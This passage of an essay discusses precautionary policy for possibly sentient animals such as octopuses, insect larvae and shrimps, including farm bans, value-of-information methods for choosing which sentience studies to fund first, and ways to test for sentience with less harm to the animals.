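The difference is larger outside farming. The second principle applies to any decision that creates a risk for a candidate, so a restaurant that boils lobsters must consider precautions even though it needs no farming licence. No equally general principle applies to a gardener who poisons slugs. The gardener may still have obligations to the slugs, but Birch's framework gives much less guidance on what they are.

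### A sliding scale and a lower threshold

Other philosophers would link precautions more directly to the probability of sentience. Fischer (2025), in *Feeder Insects*, considers the insects that zoos feed alive to other animals. The Smithsonian's National Zoo uses about 121,000 crickets and 150,000 mealworms a week. Nobody can say exactly how likely these insects are to be sentient, but Fischer thinks zoos can make progress by asking two simpler questions, whether the probability is negligible and whether it is lower than the probability that the predator is sentient.

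Fischer expects most readers to say that insects have a non-negligible probability of being sentient, but a lower one than a bird or lizard. If so, insects are entitled to some precautions, but weaker ones than those owed to a bird or lizard.

How much precaution is owed also depends on the burdens it would impose. A zoo already has a reason to keep its crickets healthy, so giving them suitable food and housing involves little sacrifice. Training a lizard to accept dead prey takes staff time and may not work, and a predator that will eat only live prey would starve if keepers withheld it. Keepers can sometimes take the smaller step of releasing a few prey animals at a time, so that the predator catches them quickly.

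Like the expected weight view, a sliding scale avoids sudden jumps, so a zoo can do something inexpensive for a mealworm before it becomes a candidate. The scale is a good guide to provisional precautions for investigation priorities, but it is less useful for deciding when a government must stop collecting evidence and act. Under the scale, an official could respond to every new study with another trivial improvement, whereas under Birch's threshold the official must also discuss the stronger options.

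Under Birch's framework, too, stronger evidence can justify stronger measures for sentience candidates. He wants a citizens' panel to consider how strong the evidence is, and he says weak evidence cannot justify radical measures. Fischer would extend the same reasoning to animals that don't qualify as candidates.

Sebo holds that any non-negligible chance of consciousness creates some duty. This view would extend consideration even further, perhaps to scallops, which Birch puts in neither category. But it only covers which beings must receive consideration, so officials would still need something like Fischer's scale to decide how much to do for them.

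### An octopus farm

Octopus farming is the one case in which Birch proposes a ban rather than licensing, because he thinks it very unlikely that a farm could ever meet reasonable welfare standards. Octopuses are mostly solitary, and crowding makes them aggressive. Their soft skin tears easily when they hit the sides of a tank, and stress sometimes makes them eat their own arms. Public aquariums keep them in separate tanks with shelters and things to explore, which would be far too expensive for a company producing cheap food.

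Nueva Pescanova, a Spanish seafood company, had planned to build the world's first commercial octopus farm in Gran Canaria. *Nueva Pescanova abandona el polémico proyecto para crear la primera granja* (Pilar, 2026) reports that the company applied in 2021 and planned to produce 3,000 tonnes a year, or up to a million octopuses. Banning such a farm can mean losing investment and jobs. According to *La granja de pulpos que prometía 65 millones y 300 empleos huye* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026), the company promised to invest 65 million euros and create about 300 jobs, although nobody ever calculated the net economic benefit.

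There is a good case that a ban on octopus farming passes Birch's four tests of proportionality. It is permissible in principle because it violates no absolute human right. It is adequate because it removes the risk to farmed octopuses. It is reasonably necessary if no affordable farm could meet the animals' needs. Birch also sees no compensating environmental benefit from farming, since farmed octopuses would have to eat fish.

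The hardest objection to answer is inconsistency, since a critic could ask why a country should ban octopus farms while it permits crowded chicken sheds. Birch's best answer is that farmers can keep chickens decently, even if many do not, whereas he sees no realistic way to farm octopuses well. That justifies treating the two kinds of farming differently, but it also strengthens the case for improving chicken sheds.

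Slaughter is another obstacle. *NGOs call for an EU ban on octopus farming* (October 2026), a letter from animal welfare groups to the European Commission, objects to a proposal to kill octopuses in ice slurry. The study it cites on the suffering this causes was about fish, so it is only indirect evidence about octopuses. But a company seeking a licence would have to show that its method was humane, and a lack of tests on octopuses would not show that.

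Several American states acted against octopus farming before the industry arrived. Washington's governor signed the first ban on 13 March 2024. There were no octopus farms anywhere in the world at the time, according to Gutzman's *Washington State Enacts World’s First Legislation to Ban Octopus Farming*. LAist reports that the law does not prohibit the sale of farmed octopus. According to *California Governor Signs Octopus Farming Ban into Law* (2024), the law California enacted that September bans both farming and sales, so a company cannot farm octopus elsewhere and sell the meat in California. Legislators had also introduced bills in Hawaii and the US Senate.

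A Colombian bill would ban intensive farming of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, as well as imports from such farms. The campaigning newsletter Herbivore Club (2026), in *Colombia Wants to Ban an Industry Before It Starts*, says the bill cites a Mexican operation where 52 per cent of the animals died. Figures from one operation cannot show that every farm would do as badly, but a licensing body would want to see this kind of evidence before approving another farm.

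Nueva Pescanova asked to withdraw its application to build an octopus farm in July 2026, and the port authority accepted in October (Arce, 2026, *Adiós a la granja de pulpos de Nueva Pescanova tras cinco años*). Libertad Digital's *Nueva Pescanova retira su solicitud para instalar una granja de pulpos* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to new administrative and regulatory obstacles from the Canary Islands government. Ordinary permit requirements can therefore stop a particular farm, but they do not prevent another company from applying. Compassion in World Farming's *Stop octopus farming and the expansion of carnivorous aquaculture* mentions reports of possible projects in Spain, Japan and Mexico.

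### A black soldier fly farm

Black soldier fly farms raise a different problem, because nobody knows enough to say whether they could meet the animals' needs. They also involve far more animals. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Best practice for farmed insect welfare*, estimate that farms worldwide produce 200 to 300 billion flies a year, most of them killed as larvae. They think insects may have simpler needs than other farmed animals, so it may be possible to farm them well. This is a reason to license and study the farms before considering a ban.

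The experts writing a code could begin with slaughter methods. Birch's *Insect welfare matters and the UK can lead the world* describes several slow ways in which companies kill larvae. Microwaving them in bulk can take as long as 15 minutes, roasting them in hot sand half an hour, and baking them on a low heat a whole day. Industrial grinders kill most larvae quickly, though some may get stuck. Laboratories often use liquid nitrogen, which kills a single small insect very quickly. A regulator could reasonably ban slow baking and require grinders that leave fewer survivors, even without knowing whether larvae feel pain.

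Rules about daily life on the farm would be much harder to write. Browning and Veit point out that nobody has validated any welfare indicator for black soldier flies. Farms usually record how many larvae die, but that figure is a poor measure of suffering that does not kill, and larvae may eat the dead before anyone counts them. Growth is not a reliable substitute, since an animal can grow well and still be in a poor state. Browning and Veit suggest starting with how the species lives in the wild, then testing which conditions the animals prefer and how hard they will work to get them. The farm could follow provisional guidelines until the results arrived.

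A regulator might also ask whether the larvae should remain investigation priorities. Browning and Veit report that the review by Gibbons and others found "substantial" evidence in newly hatched larvae of the flies' order and strong evidence in adults. Under the 2021 grading scheme, substantial evidence can be enough for legal protection when the evidence for close relatives is stronger, and a larva's closest relatives include adults of its own species. Birch cautions against generalising from adults to larvae and wants evidence about the larvae themselves. The regulator could follow Birch in classifying the larvae as investigation priorities and still treat this evidence as a reason for stricter provisional rules.

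The farm houses sentience candidates too, because it keeps some flies to adulthood for breeding. These adults have working mouths and digestive systems, and people have seen them feeding on nectar in the wild. Birch reports that companies usually let them starve, apparently believing that they do not need to eat. A farm could give them sugar solution at very little cost, without first settling what the larvae can feel.

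## Choosing which uncertain cases to study first

Birch wants researchers to gather evidence about investigation priorities urgently, but there is not enough money or laboratory time to study shrimps, larvae, spiders, snails and worms all at once. Health economists face a similar problem when they decide which medical research to fund. They use a method called value of information, which estimates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if someone did a study first.

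*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains these methods to people who model public health policies. The basic rule is that information has value only if it could change the decision. For example, a study of snails might fascinate biologists but have no value to an official who would write the same rules for snail farms whatever the result.

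### What a study is worth

Suppose a government is considering a precaution for a species of farmed animal. The precaution costs 30 per animal and, if the animals are sentient, prevents 100 of harm to each. If they aren't sentient, the 30 is wasted. The units are arbitrary, but cost and harm have to be measured on the same scale.

The government's prior is its estimate of the probability of sentience before it sees the study. If its prior is 20 per cent, the expected benefit of the precaution is 0.2 × 100 = 20. This is less than the cost, so the government does not act. It would act only if the probability were above 30 per cent.

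A perfect study would reveal for certain whether the animal is sentient. There is a 20 per cent chance that it would show the animal is sentient, in which case the government would take the precaution and gain 100 − 30 = 70. Otherwise the government would carry on doing nothing and gain nothing. The perfect study is therefore worth 0.2 × 70 = 14, and no real study of the animal's sentience could be worth more.

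Real studies make mistakes. Suppose one detects sentience 70 per cent of the time when it is present, and wrongly reports it 10 per cent of the time when it is absent. Its value takes four steps to work out:

1. The chance of a positive result is 22 per cent, made up of 14 per cent for true positives (0.2 × 0.7) and 8 per cent for false ones (0.8 × 0.1).
2. After a positive result, the probability of sentience is 0.14 ÷ 0.22, or about 64 per cent. The government now acts and expects to gain about 34.
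3. After a negative result, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. The government does nothing, as it would have done without the study.
4. The study is worth the chance of a positive result times the gain that follows, which is about 7.4.

The same reasoning gives two general formulas. Let *p* be the prior, *H* the harm that the precaution prevents if the animal is sentient, and *C* the precaution's cost. Assume *H* is greater than *C*. "Max" means the larger of the two numbers in brackets, and the zero is there because the government can always do nothing.

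- Value of perfect information = *p* × (*H* − *C*) − max(0, *pH* − *C*)
- Value of an imperfect study = P(positive) × max(0, *p*₁*H* − *C*) + P(negative) × max(0, *p*₀*H* − *C*) − max(0, *pH* − *C*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of sentience after a positive result, and *p*₀ is the probability after a negative result. Both formulas subtract what the government could expect to achieve without the study.

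If the prior is 90 per cent, the same study is worth nothing, because the government already takes the precaution and would continue even after a negative result, which would lower the probability only to 75 per cent. Perfect information would still be worth 3, because the government would drop the precaution and save 30 in the one case in ten where the animal feels nothing.

This study has some value for any prior between about 6 and 56 per cent. Its value is highest, at 12.6, when the prior is 30 per cent and the government is undecided. Below 6 per cent, even a positive result would not persuade the government to act. The calculation is consistent with the 2021 review team's advice that further research into sentience is not urgent for animals where the evidence is very strong.

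### From one study to a ranking

A funder comparing several animals needs more than these probabilities. Jackson and colleagues multiply a study's value per person by the number of people the decision will affect, then subtract its cost. For animals, the funder also has to estimate how badly each one would suffer without the precaution.

Delay also reduces a study's value. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) simulated a choice between two tests of whether a chemical is toxic. One took a year and cost $5,000, while the other took five years, cost $5 million and gave a more precise answer. In one scenario, the quick test was worth doing, but a regulator who waited for the precise test did worse than one who decided immediately, because people remained exposed for five more years. In some other scenarios, the slower test was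 worth more, even after subtracting its cost, because the regulator would not act without strong evidence.

These are the losses if the regulator does nothing while it waits. A government that takes provisional precautions, as Birch recommends for investigation priorities, can reasonably wait longer for a good study.

Finally, someone has to be willing to act on the result. The biologist Meghan Barrett's laboratory tested diets for adult black soldier flies, which farms often leave unfed. The lab's *Breaking new ground in insect neurobiology & welfare* reports that flies fed one mixture of yeast and molasses lived 25 per cent longer and produced 3.8 times as many eggs in their first eight days. Farmers who want more eggs have a reason to use this diet even if they are sure that flies feel nothing.

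The table ranks three possible studies, all as accurate as the one in the example. **All the assumptions are illustrative.** The shrimp total is rounded from the estimate in Farmed Animal Funders' *Beneath the Surface* that 440 billion are slaughtered each year, and the larva total from Barrett Lab's figure of at least 200 billion farmed black soldier flies. The snail total and all the other numbers are invented. The decision is assumed to matter for ten years, during which the number of animals stays the same and nobody takes the precaution before the result arrives.

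| | Farmed shrimps | Fly larvae | Farmed snails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of sentience | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Harm prevented per animal, if sentient | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Cost of the precaution per animal | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Value of the study per animal | 7.4 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Animals per year | 400 billion | 200 billion | 4 billion |
| Years left after the result | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that anyone acts on it | 10% | 50% | 50% |
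| Total value of the study | 1.8 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Cost of the study | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value per dollar | 8.9 million | 17.6 million | 2.4 million |
| Rank by value per dollar | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For shrimps, the total is 7.4 × 400 billion × 6 × 10 per cent. The shrimp study is worth the most overall, but it costs four times as much as the larva study, so a funder with little money would start with the larva study.

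Changing a single assumption can change this ranking. The shrimp study would come first if the chance that anyone would act on it were 25 per cent instead of 10, and the snail study would come first if snail farming were about to grow tenfold. If the prior for larvae were 5 per cent instead of 10, their study would fall from first place to last, because even a positive result would not justify the precaution. A funder should therefore vary each assumption before relying on the ranking, and check the ones that change it.

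### What the definition leaves out

Birch's definition of an investigation priority already includes a rough version of this test. Research must have a plausible chance of changing the being's classification to sentience candidate. People must also affect the being in ways that may call for precautions, so the new classification could change what they do.

Shrimps, larvae and snails all meet the definition, but it does not rank them, so a funder cannot use it to decide which to study first. It leaves out how many animals are at risk, how long the research would take, what it would cost and whether any farm or government would use the results.

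It also focuses on whether research could change an animal's category, which is not always what matters. Birch's licensing scheme covers both sentience candidates and investigation priorities, so reclassifying larvae might change little on the farm. A study of how quickly different grinders kill larvae could lead the farm to buy a better grinder without affecting the larvae's classification. For the same reason, a study of how to stun crabs might deserve funding before a study of whether spiders are sentient, even though crabs are already candidates.

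### Invented priors

The prior has a large effect on the ranking, yet there is no agreed way to choose one for most invertebrates. After a long project on invertebrate sentience, Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to do the most good, split two to two over whether to publish such numbers. They compromised on an unofficial opinion piece in which each explained their view and two gave estimates.

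Bob Fischer, who helps lead grantmaking at the Arthropoda Foundation, a funder of research on insect and shrimp welfare, rejects these numbers for most arthropods. In an online discussion of Fischer (2025), *To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs*, he argues that the evidence is so sparse that any probability would depend more on the choice of model than on the animals. He prefers to study farmed insects for which there is already some evidence, because researchers can find precautions that farms could use.

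Vasco Grilo, a donor to the foundation, objects that this neglects far larger populations. He estimates that there are more than a million soil ants and billions of soil nematodes for every farmed fly larva or mealworm. He also sees the lack of evidence about soil animals as a reason to study them, since there was once no good evidence about fly larvae either.

Grilo is right that a lack of evidence is not by itself a reason against research. His example of ants is especially strong, because Birch already counts adult ants as sentience candidates. But large numbers of animals do not make a study valuable unless someone could use the result, and it is hard to say what anyone would do differently for the ants in a field. Mal Graham, who makes most of the foundation's grant decisions with Fischer, gives this difficulty as one reason for not prioritising soil animals. She is not very confident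 about this and says the foundation would fund a round of research on their sentience if donors wanted to pay.

A funder who chooses larvae over mites without stating a probability is still making some judgement about which research is more promising. The funder can instead ask which priors would make a study worthwhile. The study in the worked example has some value for priors from about 6 to 56 per cent, so two people with priors of 10 and 40 per cent could agree that it might change a decision, though they might still disagree about whether it was worth its price.

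### Studies that change nobody's mind

The example also assumed that everyone accepted the study's error rates, but nobody can measure those rates directly because there is no independent way to check which invertebrates are sentient.

A minister might think that 60 per cent of animals without feelings would pass the test, perhaps because the test measures a trade-off like the nematode's. A positive result would raise her estimate from 20 per cent to only about 23 per cent, and she still would not act. The study would therefore be worth nothing to her, although it would be worth 7.4 to a minister who trusted it. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking sceptics before the experiment what result would change their minds.

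Rethink Priorities' *Next steps in invertebrate welfare part 1* proposed looking first for features that experts agree seem necessary for consciousness, such as nociceptors and centralised information processing. People are more likely to accept results based on these features. But an animal could have a necessary feature and still feel nothing, so finding one may not justify a costly precaution. Failing to find one would be more informative, but it would change a decision only if someone had been planning to take precautions or pay for more research.

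Some studies have little influence because they are about the wrong animal. Researchers like species that breed quickly and are easy to keep. Wild Animal Initiative's *Meet our grantees*, for example, describes a project to develop welfare indicators for wild insects using three common model species. This is a sensible way to develop a method cheaply. Someone still has to show that the indicators work in other species, and a funder should reduce the study's estimated value if they seem unlikely to.

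### Comparing suffering across species

Even if researchers knew that shrimps and larvae were both sentient, they would not know how to compare their suffering. The table assumes that the precaution prevents twice as much harm to a shrimp as to a larva, but no experiment supports that ratio.

Birch raises this problem when he discusses the WELLBY, a unit some economists use to measure a year of human life adjusted for well-being. He asks whether a dog's WELLBY should count the same as a human's, or seven times as much. Some animals may also experience time at a different speed. Researchers mostly measure human well-being by asking people how they feel, which they cannot do with a shrimp.

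This is a good reason not to set each species' funding by formula. It matters less when a funder chooses between two studies of the same animal, such as one on stunning larvae and another on how crowded their trays should be. The funder still has to compare different kinds of harm, but doesn't have to decide how much a larva can suffer compared with a shrimp.

### How funders choose

Funders that specialise in insects now spend most of their money on questions about welfare rather than sentience. Arthropoda Foundation's *Help fund insect welfare science* announced the fund in 2024. The fund's founders said they wanted "decision-relevant answers" and would start with farmed insects, mainly because they thought this was the best way to establish a stable field of research. They said they might turn to other arthropods later.

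Later that year, Arthropoda Foundation's *Support Critical Research on Insect Welfare* described three projects and said the foundation could so far afford only one:

- electrical stunning for black soldier fly larvae, at about $67,000;
- changes to crowding and to the material that larvae live in and eat, at $20,000 to $100,000;
- a system that listens for signs of distress so that farms can respond before larvae die, at about $53,000.

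The foundation did not publish a formula for choosing between them. It said the order would depend on how much money it raised, whether laboratories had graduate students available, and how much universities charged for overheads. A ranking should include these practical factors too, since they affect how much a study costs and how long it takes. The founders explained that a laboratory may have to commit now to a student who starts next year and finishes two years after that.

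In 2025 the foundation spent about $160,000 on seven studies. Its 2026 call gives priority to humane slaughter, welfare indicators, husbandry, crowding and genetics, and the foundation strongly prefers research that the industry could use, according to the notice on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Rethink Priorities has moved in a similar direction. Its early agenda concentrated on sentience, but in its *Call For Proposals* it asks for studies of the most humane way to carry out common methods of killing fly and mealworm larvae.

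Studying how to stun larvae may be worthwhile even before we find out whether they can suffer. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) describes how to check this by calculating the value of resolving one uncertainty at a time. Suppose a stunner costs 5 per larva and has a 50 per cent chance of working, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the larva is sentient. If the stunner works and the larva is sentient, it prevents harm of 100. The expected benefit is therefore 10, so the farm should already use the stunner, for an expected gain of 5.

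A test that showed for certain whether the stunner worked would let the farm stop using a useless one and raise the expected gain to 7.5, so the test is worth 2.5. The sentience study from the earlier example would raise it only to 5.9, so it is worth 0.9. But if the stunner cost 20, the test would be worth nothing, because even a working stunner would only break even. The sentience study would then be worth 2.6.

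The funders' preference therefore makes most sense for cheap precautions, and the foundation wants its stunning system to be inexpensive. Research on sentience matters more when the proposed change is expensive, such as closing farms or banning a product.

Barrett's 2023 guide for students, Effective Thesis' *Insect welfare in farmed, wild, and research contexts*, gives high priority to studies of sentience and pain in larvae, especially black soldier fly larvae and mealworms. She tells students to first check which of the eight criteria researchers have not yet tested in a species, and to contact her so that two laboratories don't run the same experiment. She also recommends studying insect orders that the main review of insect pain left out for lack of data.

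The Insect Welfare Research Society gives students awards of $2,000 for research on insect sentience and welfare. Its *Biological Recorder 3Rs Innovation Award* offers up to the same amount to amateurs who record or collect invertebrates and want to refine their methods. These grants can pay for a small experiment or a change in practice, but not for a graduate student, who often costs up to $35,000 a year in the United States.

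The same people help to run these organisations, so their agreement is weaker evidence for their priorities than it seems. Fischer is president of the Arthropoda Foundation, a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities and treasurer of the Insect Welfare Research Society. A small field may have to share staff, and doing so can prevent duplicated work. But if Fischer is wrong to favour well-studied farmed insects, all three organisations could make the same mistake. To guard against this, they could reserve some money for proposals that challenge their priorities and ask outside scientists to choose which of those to fund.

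## Testing for sentience without causing needless suffering

Some of the most persuasive tests for pain require an injured animal. To find out whether shrimps value pain relief, an experimenter has to hurt some of them and then offer them an anaesthetic. If shrimps can suffer, the experimenter has caused the kind of suffering the research was meant to prevent. Anyone who thinks this possibility is realistic enough to investigate therefore has a reason to try gentler tests first.

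A sensible order of work runs from the least harmful methods to the most harmful, and researchers would move down it only while the question remained open:

1. Existing studies, preserved specimens and brain anatomy.
2. Tests of learning, attention and working memory that use food as a reward.
3. Judgement bias tests, which look for signs of mood, and studies of play.
4. Mild stimuli that the animal can escape.
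5. Injury, with pain relief, as a last resort.

In one study, researchers injured honeybees and found that they took no more morphine than uninjured bees did. According to *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, this result is unsurprising because insects lack the opioid receptors needed to detect morphine. The bees also had access to the morphine feeder and the ordinary feeder at the same time, so even an animal with the right receptors might not have learned which one later brought relief. Checking the bees' receptors first could have led the researchers to use a different drug, or spared the bees from injury.

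### Anatomy and rewards

Researchers can use preserved brains to learn which regions an animal has and how they are connected, but not what those regions do in a living animal. The small hemiellipsoid bodies of whiteleg shrimps therefore don't settle whether the shrimps are sentient. Recording from a living brain can reveal more, but it is often invasive and should come later in an investigation. Undark's *If Insects Feel Pain, Should They Be Protected in Research?* reports that the bee researcher Lars Chittka never used to object when colleagues opened bees' heads to insert electrodes, but now wonders whether the procedure is very unpleasant for the bees.

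Memory tests with food rewards are much gentler than tests for pain, and they can still provide relevant evidence. Birch proposes that sophisticated learning, attention, working memory and planning can make an animal a sentience candidate even without evidence that it feels pain. He wants researchers to try mazes used with bees on spiders, and success could strengthen the case that spiders are sentience candidates. The task has to be demanding, because even single neurons taken from a sea slug can learn a simple one. Success would still not show that anything feels good or bad to the spider, or what its keeper should protect it from.

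### Judgement bias and play

Anxious or depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous information pessimistically. In a judgement bias test, experimenters look for the same tendency in animals. In *Shared feelings?*, Mendl (2026) counts more than 200 studies using this method, most famously on rats. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* reports that honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies are the only insects researchers have tested this way.

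Most of the early insect studies measured whether or how fast the insect approached an ambiguous colour or smell, so the objection about appetite could apply to them. In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) made bumblebees choose between two chambers instead. The bees learned that one screen colour meant strong sugar solution in one chamber and another colour meant weak solution in the other. The researchers then shook 16 bees for a minute, trapped 16 under a sponge for three seconds and left 16 alone. When the screen showed a colour in between, the stressed bees were less likely to enter the chamber they associated with strong sugar.

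Every bee made a choice, so a general loss of motivation cannot explain the difference. In a separate group, stressed bees also drank as fast as unstressed bees. However, the experimenter knew which bees had been stressed, and this could have influenced how they ran or scored the trials.

Sugar that seems to make bees optimistic may simply change how they generalise from colours they have learned. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, gave some bumblebees a surprise drop of sugar and then offered them a wider range of colours than usual. These bees made more visits to a colour between the rewarded and unrewarded ones, as an optimist might. But they made fewer visits to an unfamiliar colour on the other side of the rewarded one, which general optimism would not explain. When the researchers changed the training to remove the second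 effect, the apparent optimism disappeared too.

Chittka and colleagues respond to the appetite explanation by arguing that motivation is itself a mental state, so appealing to it does not rule out emotion. This is true, but a mental state need not be felt. Mendl points out that researchers can measure the behaviour, physiology and thinking that go with an emotion but can only infer the conscious part, and that there is evidence of unconscious emotion even in humans. A judgement bias is therefore a fairly good marker of sentience, but not proof of it.

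Experimenters can also put the animal in a good mood. Mendl describes a 2025 study that did not require shaking or trapping bees. Bumblebees spent 30 seconds with another bee that had just drunk sugar water, and then visited ambiguous flowers sooner, as if the other bee's good mood had spread to them.

Observing play is an even gentler way to test for sentience. In *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022), 45 bumblebees had a clear path to food, with loose wooden balls on one side and fixed balls on the other. Over 18 days, the bees repeatedly left the path to roll the loose balls, although this brought them no food or mates. Younger bees rolled more balls than older ones. In another experiment, bees that had found loose balls in a chamber of one colour later preferred that colour, which suggests that rolling balls was itself rewarding. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*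 describes octopuses using jets of water to push a floating object around an aquarium.

The colour preference is the most informative part of the bee study because it shows that the bees valued the activity. However, a reward might guide an animal's choices without feeling like anything. The result still suggests what keepers could put in the enclosure. An animal's failure to play is much weaker evidence, because many sentient animals may have no interest in a wooden ball.

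### Mild harm, then injury

The next step is to use a stimulus the animal dislikes but can leave. The bumblebees that weighed heat against sugar, for example, could leave the hot feeders. An animal that can leave limits its own exposure, and its decision to leave is also the measurement the experimenter needs. The stimulus should still have an upper limit, such as the 25 volts at which one hermit crab experiment stopped, because an animal might stay for reasons unrelated to comfort.

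These tests can show that an animal weighs a threat against a benefit, but not that the threat hurts. The nematode does this weighing with a simple circuit, so it may require very little neural processing. A mild stimulus may also be too weak to provoke the behaviour researchers are looking for.

Only an injured animal can show that it tends a wound or values pain relief. Crook's octopus study was influential because it looked for both. But these experiments harm animals and are hard to interpret. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* notes that local anaesthetics also affect how insects move and learn, so a treated insect might behave differently for reasons unrelated to pain. To separate these effects, experimenters need uninjured animals that receive the drug and injured animals that do not. Most of the harm falls on the injured animals without the drug.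 Experimenters can reduce it by keeping the test short and giving them pain relief as soon as it ends.

Researchers could gather evidence about pain relief with little extra harm by studying animals that are already injured. For example, shrimp breeders crush females' eyestalks, and vets treat injured pet tarantulas. Researchers could offer an anaesthetic to some of these animals, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. The conditions would be less controlled than in a laboratory, and the researchers would need to avoid giving breeders a reason to injure more shrimps.

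### Using fewer animals

William Russell and Rex Burch set out three principles for humane experiments in 1959, now known as the 3Rs. Replacement means using something other than a live animal where possible. Reduction means using no more animals than the research needs. Refinement means changing the procedures, housing and care so that each animal suffers less. Scientists who work on vertebrates already use the 3Rs widely, and others can apply them to animals that research law doesn't cover.

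Replacement is the most awkward of the three for insects, because scientists often use insects to replace vertebrates. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* recommends cockroaches for this purpose, but also suggests replacing invertebrates with computer models, cell cultures or species less likely to be sentient. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* advises against a blanket recommendation to replace vertebrates with insects. This seems right, since replacing one mouse with several hundred flies might increase the total suffering. Replacement is also limited in sentience research, because finding out whether shrimps suffer requires studying shrimps.

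Researchers could do much more to reduce the number of animals they use. Perl, Kissinger and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying trends in reporting on the ethical treatment of insects in research*, examined 1,359 insect studies published between 2003 and 2022. None reported calculating in advance how many insects it needed. This calculation helps researchers avoid harming more animals than necessary, or using so few that the study may harm them all without settling anything.

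A sequential design lets experimenters stop early if the answer is fairly clear. Suppose they want to know whether injured shrimps prefer a chamber where they have received an anaesthetic to one where they have received salt water. If the shrimps have no preference, each has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the anaesthetic chamber. The experimenters want to detect a preference strong enough to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

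A conventional plan would test 18 injured shrimps and report a preference if at least 13 chose the anaesthetic chamber. A sequential plan could keep 18 as the maximum but pause after ten:

- If nine or ten have chosen the anaesthetic chamber, stop and report a preference.
- If six or fewer have chosen it, stop and report that the test found no preference.
- If seven or eight have chosen it, test the other eight shrimps and report a preference if the total reaches 13.

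| | If shrimps have no preference | If 80% prefer the anaesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping after ten | 84% | 50% |
| Average number of injured shrimps | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| Saving compared with 18 | 37% | 22% |
| Chance of reporting a preference, sequential plan | 4% | 82% |
| Chance of reporting a preference, conventional plan | 5% | 87% |

The average in the first column is 18 − (0.84 × 8), because stopping early spares eight shrimps. It doesn't include uninjured controls. However, the sequential plan misses a real preference 18 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the conventional plan. The experimenters must also set the rules before they start. If they checked after every shrimp and stopped as soon as the result looked good, they would be more likely to mistake a chance result for a real preference.

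Savings of this size are realistic for other designs. *Increasing efficiency of preclinical research by group sequential designs* simulated experiments comparing two groups of 18 animals whose averages differed by one standard deviation, a large effect. Stopping early reduced the number of animals used to about 80 per cent of the number planned. With 36 animals in each group and a rule for also stopping experiments that were unlikely to find an effect, it saved up to 30 per cent. The paper recommends using the savings for larger samples, because many laboratory studies are too small to be reliable. For a painful test, enlarging the sample makes sense only until it is large enough to inform the decision.

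*Reduce or not reduce* explains that experimenters using some sequential methods cannot know in advance exactly how many animals they will need, so they should set stopping criteria and an upper limit. It also recommends Bayesian methods, which can use earlier results and so require fewer new animals, but says researchers rarely use them.

### Anaesthetics, endpoints and killing

Refinement is harder when nobody is sure which anaesthetics work. The Insect Welfare Research Society's *Guidelines for Protecting and Promoting Insect Welfare in Research* (2024) recommend anaesthetising insects before dissection and other procedures they might find aversive. They suggest cold, carbon dioxide or isoflurane, but note that the best method is very uncertain. An insect that has stopped moving may not yet be anaesthetised, so the guidelines advise waiting a little longer before starting. The choice of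 method also depends on the species, because some insects tolerate cold or a lack of oxygen well.

Anaesthetics can spoil an experiment. Perl and colleagues report that carbon dioxide can alter the behaviour of fruit flies for days, so an experimenter who plans to test a fly's memory might choose a different anaesthetic. Where possible, it would also help to record from the nerves, as Crook did with octopuses, because a lack of nerve activity is better evidence of relief than a lack of movement.

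A humane endpoint is the point at which experimenters will stop a procedure and either treat the animal or kill it, even if the planned test is unfinished. Under the guidelines, researchers who deliberately expose insects to severe stress should identify the earliest point at which they could kill the insects to avoid unnecessary harm. In a wound experiment on shrimps, researchers might plan to give pain relief once a shrimp has groomed its wound for long enough to answer the research question, because waiting for it to collapse would add suffering without providing useful information.

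Researchers often kill the animals even after a gentle experiment. Strang and Muth, for example, froze their bees after testing them for optimism. The guidelines recommend killing insects in less than a second or under anaesthetic, for example by crushing them completely between hard surfaces. They recommend liquid nitrogen over slower freezing in air. Common practice seems to fall well short of this. Perl and colleagues identified papers in which dissection killed the insects, and only 17 per cent of these reported using an anaesthetic first. Some researchers may have used one without mentioning it, but then anyone repeating the experiment would not know to use one.

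### Who reviews the experiments

A scientist whose experiment would injure a mouse usually has to persuade a committee that it is justified. Most invertebrates have no such protection. *Aquatic and Terrestrial Invertebrate Welfare* (Lewbart and Zachariah, 2023) reports that the United States has no regulations on the use of invertebrates in research. The European Union protects cephalopods, while New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland protect both cephalopods and decapods. According to a 2021 review cited by Undark, Norway was the only country that regulated research on any insect, and its rules covered honeybees.

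In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (2023), Birch and four colleagues suggested the 3Rs as a starting point but did not call for a new law. They looked for changes that would help both insects and researchers, such as replacing part of a student's collection of pinned insects with photographs. *Ethical Oversight for Insect Research* goes further and argues for oversight, with procedures adapted, rather than copied, from other animal research.

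Universities have started to introduce safeguards for invertebrates in research voluntarily. A survey described by the Royal Entomological Society (2026) found that 51.6 per cent of the UK institutions that responded require some form of ethics review for insect research. The true share may be lower if institutions with a policy were more likely to respond. Of the researchers surveyed, 44.6 per cent thought that review improved research quality and 39.6 per cent thought it made no difference, though some worried about paperwork and restrictions. Aberystwyth University's *Invertebrate Code of Ethics* calls for appropriate anaesthesia, pain relief and humane endpoints even for animals outside UK research law.

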